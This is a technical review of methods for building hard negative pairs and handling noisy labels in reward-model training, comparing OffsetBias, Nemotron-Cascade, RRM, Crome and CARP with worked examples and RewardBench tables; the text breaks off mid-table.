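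Four methods produce hard negatives in different ways. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write fluent answers that miss the request. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA reward-model data in which the bad response comes from the better of two models. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reuses responses to other prompts. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), edits one quality of a response at a time.

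The table uses the prompt "How do I keep cut basil fresh for a week?" to show the kind of pair each method would make, with invented responses. A good short answer is to stand the stems in a glass of water at room temperature, because cold blackens the leaves.

| Method | Prompt | Response A | Response B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias, off-topic | Keeping cut basil fresh | The short correct answer | A detailed guide to drying basil | A is better |
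| OffsetBias, wrong fact | Keeping cut basil fresh | The short correct answer | A confident answer that recommends the fridge | A is better |
| Nemotron-Cascade | Keeping cut basil fresh | The weaker model's answer to the prompt | The stronger model's guide to drying basil | A is better |
| RRM | Keeping cut basil fresh | Any answer to the prompt | A good answer about wine stains | A is better |
| RRM, tie | Keeping cut basil fresh | A good answer about wine stains | A poor answer about bicycle tyres | Tie |
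| Crome, edit | Keeping cut basil fresh | The short correct answer | The same answer with "room temperature" changed to "the fridge" | A is better |
| Crome, tie | What is the capital of Peru? | The short correct answer about basil | The edited answer about basil | Tie |

### Fluent answers that miss the request

Park and colleagues began with the mistakes of judge models, which are language models that read a prompt and two responses and pick the better one. They ran six judges on existing tests, guessed what had attracted the judges to the wrong responses, and checked each guess on further examples. Six biases held up for most of the judges:

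- **Length:** favouring the longer response.
- **Concreteness:** favouring figures, technical terms and named sources.
- **Empty reference:** when the prompt asks for a summary but includes no text, favouring a response that invents the text over one that asks for it.
- **Content continuation:** favouring a response that carries on a supplied passage instead of doing what the prompt asks.
- **Nested instruction:** favouring a response to a question inside the supplied passage.
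- **Familiar knowledge:** favouring a well-known fact or saying over what the prompt asked for.

EvalBiasBench is a test made of 80 response pairs. In each pair, the worse response has one of the six features that attract judges, and the test's creators all agreed that it was objectively worse. Outside the length category, neither response is more than twice as long as the other, because length began to affect a judge's accuracy beyond that ratio.

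For training data, they first asked GPT-4 to write wrong answers that showed a particular bias, but had trouble getting ones that were difficult enough. Asking for a particular kind of error worked better. Their off-topic recipe has five steps:

1. GPT-4 rewrites the prompt as a similar one with a different correct answer.
2. GPT-4 checks that the two prompts ask for different things.
3. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, answers the original prompt, or the developer reuses an answer from an existing dataset.
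4. GPT-4 answers the rewritten prompt.
5. The weaker answer becomes the chosen response to the original prompt, and GPT-4's answer becomes the rejected one.

GPT-4's guide to drying basil may be accurate and well organised, but it doesn't help someone who wants fresh leaves next week, so nobody has to compare the two responses to know which is better.

In the other recipe, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus deliberately writes a flawed response to the original prompt. The response might include a wrong fact, end too early, add irrelevant material, omit something necessary or drift from the instruction. As an example of a wrong fact, the models are shown an otherwise accurate description of the kookaburra that calls the bird native to Korea. GPT-4 then checks each response and discards any that turned out correct. The chosen response comes from an existing dataset.

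Finally, Park and colleagues dropped every pair that two fairly weak judges both got right. This filter and the earlier checks removed about 60% of what the models had written, leaving 3,062 off-topic pairs and 5,442 with deliberate errors.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on about 268,000 existing examples, with and without the new pairs. They also added the pairs to an existing reward model. The table shows accuracy on EvalBiasBench.

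| Bias | Judge without | Judge with | Reward model without | Reward model with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 76.5% | 85.3% | 41.2% | 82.4% |
| Concreteness | 92.9% | 100% | 100% | 92.9% |
| Empty reference | 34.6% | 92.3% | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| Content continuation | 83.3% | 95.8% | 91.7% | 100% |
| Nested instruction | 29.2% | 50.0% | 58.3% | 83.3% |
| Familiar knowledge | 75.0% | 83.3% | 91.7% | 58.3% |
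| All | 66.3% | 85.0% | 71.3% | 77.5% |

The judge improved on all six biases. The reward model improved a great deal on length but got worse on three others. These percentages are based on very few examples. Overall, the reward model got five more pairs right out of 80, and on familiar knowledge it dropped from 11 correct out of 12 to 7. Park and colleagues take that drop as a sign that their recipes may not cover all six biases.

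The reward models being compared also differ in more than their data. To avoid overwriting what the existing model had learned, they trained a second reward model on the new pairs and some of the old data, then merged the weights of the two models. Merging can itself affect accuracy, so the judge is a cleaner test of the new pairs.

Another experiment removed each recipe in turn from the judge's training data. Removing the off-topic pairs lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 67.2% on LLMBar, which tests whether judges notice that a response fails to follow the instruction. On two broader tests, accuracy fell by less than half a point. Park and colleagues had adapted the off-topic recipe from one used to build part of LLMBar, so most of its benefit appeared on pairs similar to the training pairs. Removing the deliberate errors lowered accuracy by between 3 and 6 points on all three tests.

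### The better writer gives the worse answer

NVIDIA adopted the off-topic recipe for Nemotron-Cascade in December 2025. Its reward model trained on 82,000 pairs, with about 46,000 from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and the remaining 36,000 or so from NVIDIA's own work. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each prompt to make it slightly off-topic, and NVIDIA checked the quality of the rewrites by hand and with a language model. DeepSeek-V3-0324, the stronger of the two versions, wrote the rejected response by answering the rewritten prompt, and the earlier DeepSeek-V3 wrote the chosen response.

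Pairs like these counter the reward model's tendency to favour the style of whichever model usually wins. If the stronger model's response wins in 80 of 100 ordinary pairs, a reward model that could detect only authorship would minimise its loss by scoring that model's responses log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, points higher. Adding 60 pairs in which the stronger model answers the wrong question and loses would give each model 80 wins in 160 pairs, and the gap that minimises loss would fall to zero. The reward model could then lower its loss only by using something other than authorship, such as whether the response answers the prompt.

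This method only works if the stronger model writes the bad answers, because the weaker model's clumsier style would reveal which answers were bad. Wang and colleagues also point out that such pairs would be too easy for the reward model to learn from.

NVIDIA also asked strong models for subtly wrong answers, but reports that this failed. That conflicts with the OffsetBias experiment, where deliberate errors helped on every test. Differences in the prompts, the filtering or the models may explain the conflict. For example, a 72-billion-parameter reward model may already reject errors that an 8-billion-parameter judge misses.

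NVIDIA's final reward model scored 95.15% on RewardBench, but the accompanying experiments compare starting models, not datasets, so they don't show how much the reversed pairs contributed. NVIDIA did find that smaller reward models were more influenced by a response's style than larger ones were, so small models may benefit more from pairs in which the better-styled response is the rejected one.

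### Responses borrowed from other prompts

Both responses in an ordinary pair answer the same prompt, so a reward model can often pick the winner without using the prompt at all. Liu and colleagues describe this problem with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects:

prompt and responses → S, how well each response serves the prompt → C, the preference label

responses alone → A, artifacts such as length and formatting → C?

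The question mark labels the second arrow, which a good reward model should not have. When S and A always rise and fall together, as correctness and length did in the earlier two-feature example, the data can't show whether that arrow exists.

The graph suggests two ways to separate them. If artifacts don't affect the label, changing the prompt while keeping the same two responses should be able to change the label, even though the artifacts stay the same. A response that fits the prompt should also still rank higher when the developer replaces the other response with irrelevant ones of different lengths and formats.

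Liu and colleagues get both kinds of pair by shuffling responses among prompts. They label the results by three rules:

- If both responses belong to the prompt, keep the original label.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, it wins, even if annotators originally rejected it.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, the pair is a tie.

Suppose the basil prompt has two answers, and the shuffle brings in two answers about wine stains and two about bicycle tyres. These six answers make 15 pairs under the basil prompt. One is the original pair, eight pair a basil answer with an irrelevant one, and six are ties between irrelevant answers. A neatly formatted answer about wine stains that wins under its own prompt loses to both basil answers here, so neat formatting predicts the label less well.

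The reward model is pairwise (it takes both responses as input and predicts which would win), so the target for a tie is a probability of 0.5. Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 pairs and produced 14 new ones for each. They ran an ordinary reward model on half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the target by at least 0.2. The final training set had 2.4 million pairs, which implies that about a third of the pairs they tested passed the filter.

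RRM scored 84.15% on RewardBench, compared with 80.61% for the ordinary model. Accuracy on the benchmark's harder chat comparisons rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that maths and code depend less on the artifacts their method removes. RRM trained on more than three times as many pairs as the ordinary model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from which pairs were added rather than how many.

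The clearest change was in length. When the ordinary reward model selected the best of 64 responses, the selected responses averaged 2,992 characters. With RRM, they averaged 1,770, and their length-corrected win rate against GPT-4's answers rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. The ties contributed little. For policies trained with DPO, leaving them out lowered the corrected win rate from 52.5% to 51.7% and slightly raised the score on another chat benchmark.

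Liu and colleagues also planted an artifact by adding the words "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses. They trained an ordinary reward model and RRM on this data, then put the same words in front of some new responses at random. When choosing the best of several responses, RRM picked the ones with the added words less often than the ordinary model did.

They claim to prove that adding shuffled pairs completely removes the causal link from artifacts to labels, but that claim is too strong. The original pairs remain in the training set, and the chosen response is longer in about 60% of them, so the shuffled pairs only weaken the correlation between length and preference.

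### Editing one quality at a time

An answer about wine stains differs from an answer about basil in nearly every way, so rejecting it teaches the reward model little about what makes a basil answer good. Srivastava and colleagues criticise this kind of augmentation as coarse. Crome instead makes counterfactuals, which in this case are versions of a response as it would have been if one quality had been different. The recipe has five steps:

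1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for the question, such as accuracy, relevance or clarity.
2. It rewrites a good answer to make one of those qualities worse, or a poor answer to make one better, changing as little else as possible.
3. The better version of each answer becomes the chosen response, after a check that the edit worked.
4. The developer puts pairs of answers, both edited and original, under an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
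5. An ordinary reward model scores all the new pairs, and the developer keeps those on which it is unsure or wrong.

In the basil example, one edit changes only "room temperature" to "the fridge". Another might correct a rejected answer that recommends the fridge, and the corrected version would then be preferred. Neither version answers the question about the capital of Peru, so the two are equally useless as responses to it.

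A tie needs its own loss. For a margin m between the two tied responses, Crome uses

loss = −½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

The loss is lowest, at about 0.69, when the two responses have equal scores. If either response scores 2 points higher, the loss rises to about 1.13. The developer doesn't have to identify the artifact that distinguishes the responses or label it for the reward model.

Srivastava and colleagues trained ordinary, RRM and Crome reward models on UltraFeedback and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to make the edits. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for models built on Gemma 2 9B.

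| Reward model | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 81.22% | 82.54% | 87.84% |
| Bradley-Terry | 79.14% | 83.46% | 85.46% |

Crome's advantage over RRM came mostly from safety in the Bradley-Terry test, and from safety and reasoning in the pairwise test. RRM did better than Crome on the harder chat comparisons in the Bradley-Terry test and in both versions of a second test with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Crome's edits therefore don't fully replace off-topic responses.

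In a best-of-32 test, GPT-4 compared the responses that Crome and RRM selected. It preferred Crome's in 45.5% of comparisons, preferred RRM's in 22.0%, and called the rest ties. Crome was also more accurate than the other two models on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording that should preserve a response's meaning, including paraphrases and added irrelevant text, although it had never trained on such rewordings.

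### What else an edit changes

Changing one quality of a response usually changes others. Making an explanation clearer often makes it longer, and removing a fact makes it shorter. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their edits are approximations and may also change irrelevant features.

The ties are meant to correct this. Suppose an edit lowers accuracy by one unit and shortens the answer by half a unit. From that pair alone, a linear reward model could learn to put some weight on length. When the same two answers appear under the question about Peru, their accuracy on basil no longer matters but they still differ in length, so the tie label pushes the weight on length towards zero.

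A neural reward model might instead learn to ignore length in irrelevant answers but still reward it in relevant ones. Crome's results on reworded responses suggest that what the model learns from irrelevant answers carries over at least partly to relevant ones. Every version of Crome trained with ties was also more robust than one trained only on edits.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried making ties that keep the original question. In one method, they paraphrased an answer and labelled the two versions equal, but a paraphrase can accidentally change the substance. In another, they rewrote the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style. This method did best on the reworded responses, while ties under unrelated questions did best on RewardBench.

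Their theoretical guarantee is weaker support than it looks because it assumes perfect edits and assumes that changing a real quality never changes an irrelevant feature. They contradict the second assumption elsewhere, when they explain that ties are needed because such changes do happen.

The quality of an edit also depends on what the editing model knows. If the model has the facts about basil backwards, asking it for a more accurate answer will produce a less accurate one that is labeled as better. Srivastava and colleagues tested how much the choice of editor mattered by replacing Gemini with the smaller Gemma 3 27B. Crome's pairwise accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.2%, still above RRM's 82.5%.

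### The marks of the generating model

A language model leaves traces in everything it writes, such as repeated phrases or a tendency to end with a summary. If one model writes all the rejected responses, a reward model can learn to penalise those traces instead of the intended fault.

According to Park and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred responses in existing judge-training data. OffsetBias has some protection because its new pairs mostly reject GPT-4's style, which offsets that advantage. Park and colleagues warn that adding too many of these pairs creates the opposite bias, and recommend them only as a supplement to other data. In the example with two writers, adding 200 reversed pairs instead of 60 would leave the stronger writer with 80 wins and 220 losses. The reward model would then do best by scoring the stronger writer about a point lower than the weaker one.

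NVIDIA's data may be more exposed to a shortcut in which the reward model learns to recognize which model wrote a response instead of checking its topic. As NVIDIA describes the new pairs, the earlier version of DeepSeek-V3 always wins and the later version always loses. The HelpSteer responses come from models that predate both versions, so they contain no examples that break this pattern. The two versions probably write alike, which would make them harder to tell apart. Adding pairs in which the later version's guide to drying basil wins under a prompt about drying basil would be a fuller remedy, because the same text would then be right for one prompt and wrong for another.

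RRM already has this property, and it adds no new traces because it adds no new text. Crome's editing model writes some of the chosen responses and some of the rejected ones, so its traces should roughly cancel if the filter keeps similar numbers of each.

Developers can also leave the data alone and penalise known artifacts during training. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, measure features such as length, tone and flattery in each response. Their loss requires a larger margin when the two responses in a pair are similar in these features, and adds a penalty when scores across a batch correlate with any of them. But the developer has to name the features beforehand and might overlook the habits of a particular model.

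### How far off topic?

Many constructed responses are easy to reject. The checks and filters in OffsetBias removed more than half of the generated pairs, and RRM's filter removed about two thirds. If a question is about fresh basil, a reward model could reject a response about wine stains by matching a few words. Rejecting a guide to drying basil requires closer reading, and rejecting an answer that drifts from fresh to dried basil halfway through is even harder.

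*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested slightly off-topic responses. A language model wrote two longer versions of good responses, one that stayed on topic and one that strayed slightly from the question. An ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model preferred the on-topic version only 50.0% of the time, no better than chance. So off-topic responses can be hard negatives if the drift is small enough.

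Lu and colleagues' own method, CARP, adds no new pairs. It estimates how much of the prompt someone could recover from the response alone. It assumes that a response's embedding is the sum of two parts, one determined by what the prompt asks for and the other by unrelated matters such as style. To separate the parts, they collected four responses to each of 20,000 prompts, including three from different language models, and trained a small decoder to predict the prompt's embedding from each response. The features that the four responses share mostly reflect the prompt, while their differences in style tend to average out.

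The decoder's squared error, s, measures how poorly a response fits its prompt. CARP adds it to the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(m + k(s_chosen − s_rejected)),

where m is the margin and k sets the strength of the adjustment. At a margin of 1, the ordinary gradient has a size of 0.27. If the chosen response fits the prompt better and the added term is −1, the size rises to 0.50. If the chosen response fits worse and the term is +1, it falls to 0.12. Training therefore relies more on pairs in which people preferred the response that fits the prompt, and less on pairs where something else may have won them over.

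Training the decoder on several writers also addresses the problem of the marks a generating model leaves in its text. In a test on 300 responses, the decoder gave the original a lower error than a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. A decoder trained on 80,000 prompts with one response each did so 83.3% of the time, so variety among the writers helped more than extra prompts. The decoder did no better than chance at separating chosen responses from rejected ones, so it measures relevance, not overall quality.

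CARP raised the 9-billion-parameter model's RewardBench accuracy from 83.22% to 86.83%, compared with 85.93% for Lu and colleagues' version of RRM. With the 2-billion-parameter model, RRM scored higher. On the slightly off-topic rewrites, CARP preferred the on-topic version 64.2% of the time, which is better than chance but means it ranked more than a third of the pairs wrongly.

CARP does not help with an answer that wrongly recommends the fridge, because that answer fits the prompt as well as the correct one does. Lu and colleagues warn that their score may reward responses that are relevant but false. Deliberately adding errors to responses or editing their accuracy addresses this problem directly.

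### When the on-topic response should lose

RRM's rule ranks any response written for a prompt above any response borrowed from another prompt. This works only if even the rejected response is acceptable. If someone asks how to break into a neighbour's house, the best response declines, and the rejected response might give lock-picking instructions. The rule would rank those instructions above a harmless answer about wine stains borrowed from another prompt.

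The table compares RewardBench results by category, before and after each method. All models have 8 or 9 billion parameters. Their training data and starting models differ, so the changes are more informative than the final scores.

| Method and test | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias | 99.4% → 97.2% | 65.1% → 80.7% | 87.8% → 89.0% | 86.4% → 90.6% |
| RRM, original test | 97.8% → 96.5% | 51.5% → 65.6% | 78.5% → 83.9% | 94.6% → 90.6% |
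| RRM, in the Crome paper (pairwise) | 97.9% → 97.1% | 63.6% → 71.1% | 77.5% → 74.7% | 85.9% → 87.3% |
| RRM, in the CARP paper | 96.4% → 97.2% | 63.4% → 68.0% | 89.7% → 81.0% | 82.9% → 91.4% |
| Crome (pairwise) | 97.9% → 97.5% | 63.6% → 72.3% | 77.5% → 87.1% | 85.9% → 94.4% |
| CARP | 96.4% → 94.7% | 63.4% → 68.9% | 89.7% → 88.2% | 82.9% → 89.9% |

Every method improved accuracy on the harder chat comparisons. RRM's safety accuracy rose in the original test but fell by about 3 points in the Crome paper's pairwise test and by about 9 in the CARP paper. The labelling rule may explain these falls, but none of the tests isolates its effect, and Lu and colleagues had to adapt RRM's ties to a Bradley-Terry model. RRM's reasoning accuracy fell in the original test but not in either later test.

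CARP has a similar weakness, because a refusal can look like a failure to address the prompt. Lu and colleagues reduce the problem by switching off the adjustment when the chosen response fits the prompt much worse than the rejected one, which affects about 7% of their training pairs. CARP's safety accuracy still fell slightly. Crome's safety accuracy rose by almost 10 points, perhaps because its language model can list safety among the qualities that matter for a given question, whereas RRM and CARP treat relevance as good for every question.

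## When do hard pairs do more harm than good?

Searching for pairs with negative margins finds mislabelled pairs as well as hard negatives. Whether the mined pairs help depends largely on the proportion of each.

### How many mined labels are wrong?

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, and in 100 of them the annotator chose the worse response. A reward model scores the better response higher 90% of the time, whether or not the label is right. Its ranking therefore contradicts the label in 90 of the 900 correctly labelled pairs, where the model is wrong, and in 90 of the 100 mislabelled pairs, where it is right. A developer who mines the pairs with negative margins, where the model scores the rejected response higher, gets these 180 pairs. Half of them are mislabelled, compared with 10% of the whole dataset.

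If a share e of the labels are wrong and the reward model is right with probability a, the share of wrong labels among the negative margins is

e·a / (e·a + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

| Accuracy of the reward model | Wrong labels among mined pairs if 10% of all labels are wrong | If 25% of all labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21% | 44% |
| 80% | 31% | 57% |
| 90% | 50% | 75% |
| 95% | 68% | 86% |

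The share passes one half once the reward model is more accurate than the labels. The formula assumes that the model hasn't memorised the wrong labels. If it trained on the same pairs, it may already give some of the wrong labels positive margins, and the search would miss those.

Some developers do the opposite and drop the pairs with negative margins as probable errors. In the example, this removes the same 180 pairs that mining selects and leaves 820, only ten of them mislabelled. But the removed pairs include the 90 correctly labelled ones that the reward model gets wrong, which are the ones that could correct it.

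A second label can help separate labeling errors from hard negatives, as human verification did for Skywork-Reward-V2. Suppose half of the mined pairs are mislabeled, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which an independent judge confirms the original label. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the error rate falls from 50% to 10%. If the judge is right on only 60% of these pairs, the error rate falls only to 40%.

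### Labels are less accurate on close pairs

Judges seem to be less accurate on hard pairs. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on OpenAI's summarisation data, in which annotators rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 9. When Llama 3.3 70B labelled the same pairs, it agreed with the human choice less often if the annotator had been less confident. A reward model trained on AI labels showed the same pattern. Some of the disagreement may come from annotator errors, since unsure annotators are also more likely to be wrong.

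People often disagree with one another as well. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, and 72.6% among the people who labelled OpenAI's training data. If every pair has a right answer and two annotators each independently pick it with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 72.6% would then imply that each is right about 84% of the time, and 63% would imply about 75%.

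When label errors cluster on close pairs, selecting near ties is risky even if the developer ignores the sign of the margin. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 pairs are close and 30% of their labels are wrong, while the other 800 have an error rate of 5%. The full dataset still has 100 wrong labels, an error rate of 10%, but a developer who selects only the 200 close pairs trains on data with an error rate of 30%.

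### What low-margin pairs contain

Wang and colleagues examined the low-margin pairs in HH-RLHF. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders and defined each pair's preference strength as the average of its ten margins. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, even though all ten models had trained on them.

They then had GPT-4 relabel a held-out set. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels among the 500 pairs with the highest preference strength, 54.4% among pairs with a strength near zero, and 16.4% among the 500 pairs with the lowest strength. In one ambiguous pair, with a strength of almost exactly zero, a user asks for help with a running routine, and both responses just ask what kind the user wants.

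Next, they divided the training data into tenths by preference strength and trained a reward model on each. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and models trained on the next two scored about 50%. The remaining tenths were useful, although the highest was not the best. The model trained on the highest tenth fitted its pairs very quickly while its validation loss rose, which suggests that it had learned some superficial pattern.

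These 2024 experiments also revealed a problem with testing that still applies. On the original validation set, the ordinary reward model outscored models trained on corrected labels. Wang and colleagues think it had learned the annotators' errors, because its accuracy on GPT-4's labels was unstable. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, a perfect reward model scores only 75%, so a developer who cleans the training data may see test accuracy fall.

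In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) sort pairs by how their loss changes over several passes through the data. Robust pairs have a low loss. Non-robust pairs have a high loss, and the model's predictions usually differ from their labels. Ambiguous pairs have a loss that varies a lot, and the predictions are close to random. To compare the groups, they trained reward models on subsets half the size of the full dataset and used each reward model to train a policy. GPT-4 compared the policies' responses with reference responses, and the table leaves out ties.

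| Training pairs | Helpfulness: won / lost | Harmlessness: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 40.7% / 21.6% | 64.3% / 17.7% |
| Full dataset | 32.0% / 25.0% | 40.3% / 20.7% |
| Non-robust | 20.3% / 30.0% | 34.0% / 20.0% |
| Ambiguous | 25.3% / 47.4% | 23.3% / 18.0% |

Training on half of the data worked better than training on all of it. The ambiguous pairs led to the most losses on helpfulness, more than the pairs the model usually disagreed with. The experiment doesn't show that every non-robust pair is harmful, because the non-robust group probably mixes wrong labels with hard negatives.

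A reward model that filters its own data tends to keep the labels that agree with its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues therefore train two reward models together in Collaborative Reward Modeling. In each batch, each model picks the 70–80% of pairs on which its loss is lowest, and the other model trains on them. Before each pass through the data, the method sorts the pairs from widest to narrowest margin, which helps the two models progress at a similar rate.

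The table shows RewardBench accuracy for 3-billion-parameter models trained on HH-RLHF, with and without extra label errors.

| Method | Original labels | 40% of pairs flipped at random |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5% | 64.4% |
| One model filters its own data | 71.2% | 67.6% |
| Two models, without the easy-to-hard order | 75.1% | 72.3% |
| Two models, with the order | 77.6% | 74.4% |

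Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. In another test, two 3-billion-parameter Qwen models trained together reached 77.2%, while a single 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.0% with only slightly less computation.

With 40% of the labels flipped, Zhang and colleagues looked at the 40% of pairs on which the ordinary reward model had the highest loss and found that 78% of them had flipped labels. A developer who mined these pairs as hard negatives would have been training mostly on errors. Random flips are probably easier to detect than human mistakes, though, because they affect clear pairs as often as close ones.

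### Starting with easy pairs

Lin and colleagues take another approach, which is to build many of the pairs so that they need no judge and leave the hardest ones until last. They use three kinds of pair:

- **Contrastive pairs:** A language model writes one response with instructions to answer well and another with instructions to answer badly. If someone complains about a neighbour's loud music, the good response might sympathise and the bad one might swear.
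- **Bridging pairs:** These set an ordinary response against either a deliberately bad one or a deliberately good one.
- **Random pairs:** The model answers twice without special instructions, and Llama 3.3 70B chooses between the two responses.

The reward model trains on the pairs in that order, with ordinary-against-bad bridging pairs before good-against-ordinary ones. Each of the four stages uses a quarter of the prompts, so only a quarter of the pairs need an AI label. The instructions don't always produce the intended ranking. GPT-4o rated the bridging response meant to be worse as the better one in 11–15% of cases when the 2-billion-parameter Gemma wrote the responses, but in only 1–3% when the 32-billion-parameter Qwen did.

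The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained policy's responses to those of the starting model, Llama 3 8B.

| Training pairs | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs only | 88% | 90% | 85% |
| Contrastive pairs only | 85% | 88% | 81% |
| All three kinds, easy to hard | 93% | 95% | 92% |
| The same stages in a shuffled order | 86% | 87% | 85% |
| The same stages, hard to easy | 80% | 82% | 81% |

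The full sequence also improved the reward models. With Llama 3 8B, accuracy on human-labelled summaries was 82% after training on random pairs, 78% after contrastive pairs and 89% after the full sequence. The improvement was especially large on summaries where the annotators had been unsure. Training on easy pairs alone is therefore not enough, even if most of their labels are right.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the order. The shuffled version rearranges whole stages, so the reward model still trains on one kind of pair at a time and may finish on easy ones. The comparison doesn't include the usual approach of mixing all the pairs throughout training.

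Lin and colleagues ran a fairer test of order by using only random pairs. In one version, they sorted the pairs with the reward model being trained, putting those with the largest score differences first. This raised win rates by 1 to 7 percentage points across three models and three tasks, compared with the usual training on random pairs. But when they sorted with a separate 70-billion-parameter reward model, Llama 3 8B did 3 points worse on both harmlessness and helpfulness. So order can help, but the benefit depends on which model measures the difficulty.

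### The dispute over difficult pairs

Two studies give apparently opposite advice. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends removing the hardest pairs because they exceed what the model can learn, while *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) recommends keeping only the hardest ones.

Both measure difficulty with DPO. A policy trained with DPO has an implicit reward for each response, which depends on how much more likely the response has become since training began. The margin for a pair is

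m = β · [log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))].

Gao and colleagues rank pairs by their loss, −log σ(m), where m is the margin, and Qi and colleagues rank them by the margin directly. The loss falls as the margin rises, so for a given model both methods produce the same ranking, with the most negative margins at the hard end, though the studies differ in other ways.

| | Study that removes hard pairs | Study that keeps hard pairs |
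|---|---|---|
| Model that measures difficulty | The model to be trained, after DPO on the other half of the data | A separate 8-billion-parameter model that has already had preference training |
| Pairs kept | The easiest 50% or 60% | The hardest 10% |
| What it trains | Policies with 3 to 14 billion parameters | A 2-billion-parameter reward model and an 8-billion-parameter policy |
| Judge of the policies | A reward model, ArmoRM | GPT-4o |

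Gao and colleagues tested four policies with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets, and all four did better without the hardest pairs. On UltraFeedback, including those pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. The order of the remaining pairs made little difference.

To check whether wrong labels were to blame, they reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of the smaller dataset. This didn't help, and they concluded that label errors were not the main cause. But reversing a group of labels reduces errors only if more than half of them are wrong. If 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and all 100 are among the hardest 400, reversing those 400 leaves 300 wrong labels. The test therefore suggests only that most of the hardest labels were right. It doesn't rule out errors as a cause of the harm, and the harm was greater on UltraFeedback, which has known labelling errors. Wang and colleagues did get better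 results by reversing the labels on the lowest 20% of HH-RLHF, which is consistent with most of those labels being wrong.

Their better evidence that capacity matters comes from Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. The best share of the data to use rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Both models had the same labels, so label errors alone can't explain the change, although larger models might also cope better with errors.

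Qi and colleagues trained reward models as well as policies. The table shows the reward models' overall RewardBench accuracy.

| Dataset | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

The hardest tenth of the data beat a random tenth every time but beat the full dataset only once. Qi and colleagues say their method beats the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases, but it does so in only 11 of their 20 reward-model scores. On Skywork, accuracy on reasoning fell from 83.5% with all the data to 61.4% with the hardest tenth. A random tenth scored 63.4%, so most of that loss came from using less data.

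Policies did better with the hardest tenth of the pairs than with the full dataset on seven of eight scores. Some of that gain may come from using less data. On Skywork, the length-corrected win rate was 18.1% with all the pairs, 19.6% with a random tenth and 20.6% with the hardest tenth.

Training on the hardest 5% of SHP produced a reward model with 62.8% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for the hardest 10%. Lack of data is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since 5% of SHP is still about 19,000 pairs. The pairs with the most negative margins may be mislabeled especially often, but checking this would require a comparison with a random 5%. The theory behind the method shows that small margins give the largest gradients when no margin is negative, so it doesn't cover the pairs with negative margins, which the selection rule takes first.

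The studies' recommendations conflict more than their results. A developer could drop the hardest few per cent of pairs as probable errors and still gain more from moderately hard pairs than from easy ones. The results conflict most clearly on UltraFeedback, where both studies train policies of similar size. If the hardest half of the pairs is harmful, training on only the hardest tenth should work badly, but Qi and colleagues got a length-corrected win rate of 18.4% that way, the same as with the full dataset.

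A likely reason is that the two studies select different pairs. An implicit reward adds up a contribution from every word, so long responses can have large margins in either direction. The pairs that Qi and colleagues selected from Skywork were longer than average. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, their hardest tenth produced a reward model with 70.5% accuracy on RewardBench, whereas the tenth with the lowest preference strength, as measured by the ten reward models, produced one that did worse than chance on its own validation set. The tests differ, but the gap suggests that Qi and colleagues' method selects fewer mislabeled pairs.

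Qi and colleagues compared their method with one they attribute to Gao and colleagues, and theirs usually did better. But they describe the other method as choosing pairs with wide margins and low uncertainty, and they limited it to 10% of the data instead of the recommended 50%. Settling the dispute would require separate training runs on the easiest, middle and hardest pairs, all using the same scoring model, policy and judge.

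### What each remedy gives up

Most remedies for doubtful labels change the probability that the reward model should assign to the recorded choice. If this target is t, the loss is

loss = −t log σ(m) − (1 − t) log σ(−m),

and its derivative with respect to the margin is σ(m) − t. Ordinary training sets t to 1. A soft label uses a smaller value such as 0.9, a tie uses 0.5 and a reversed label uses 0. The table shows the effect on a pair with a margin of −2.

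| Remedy | Size and direction of the gradient step | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
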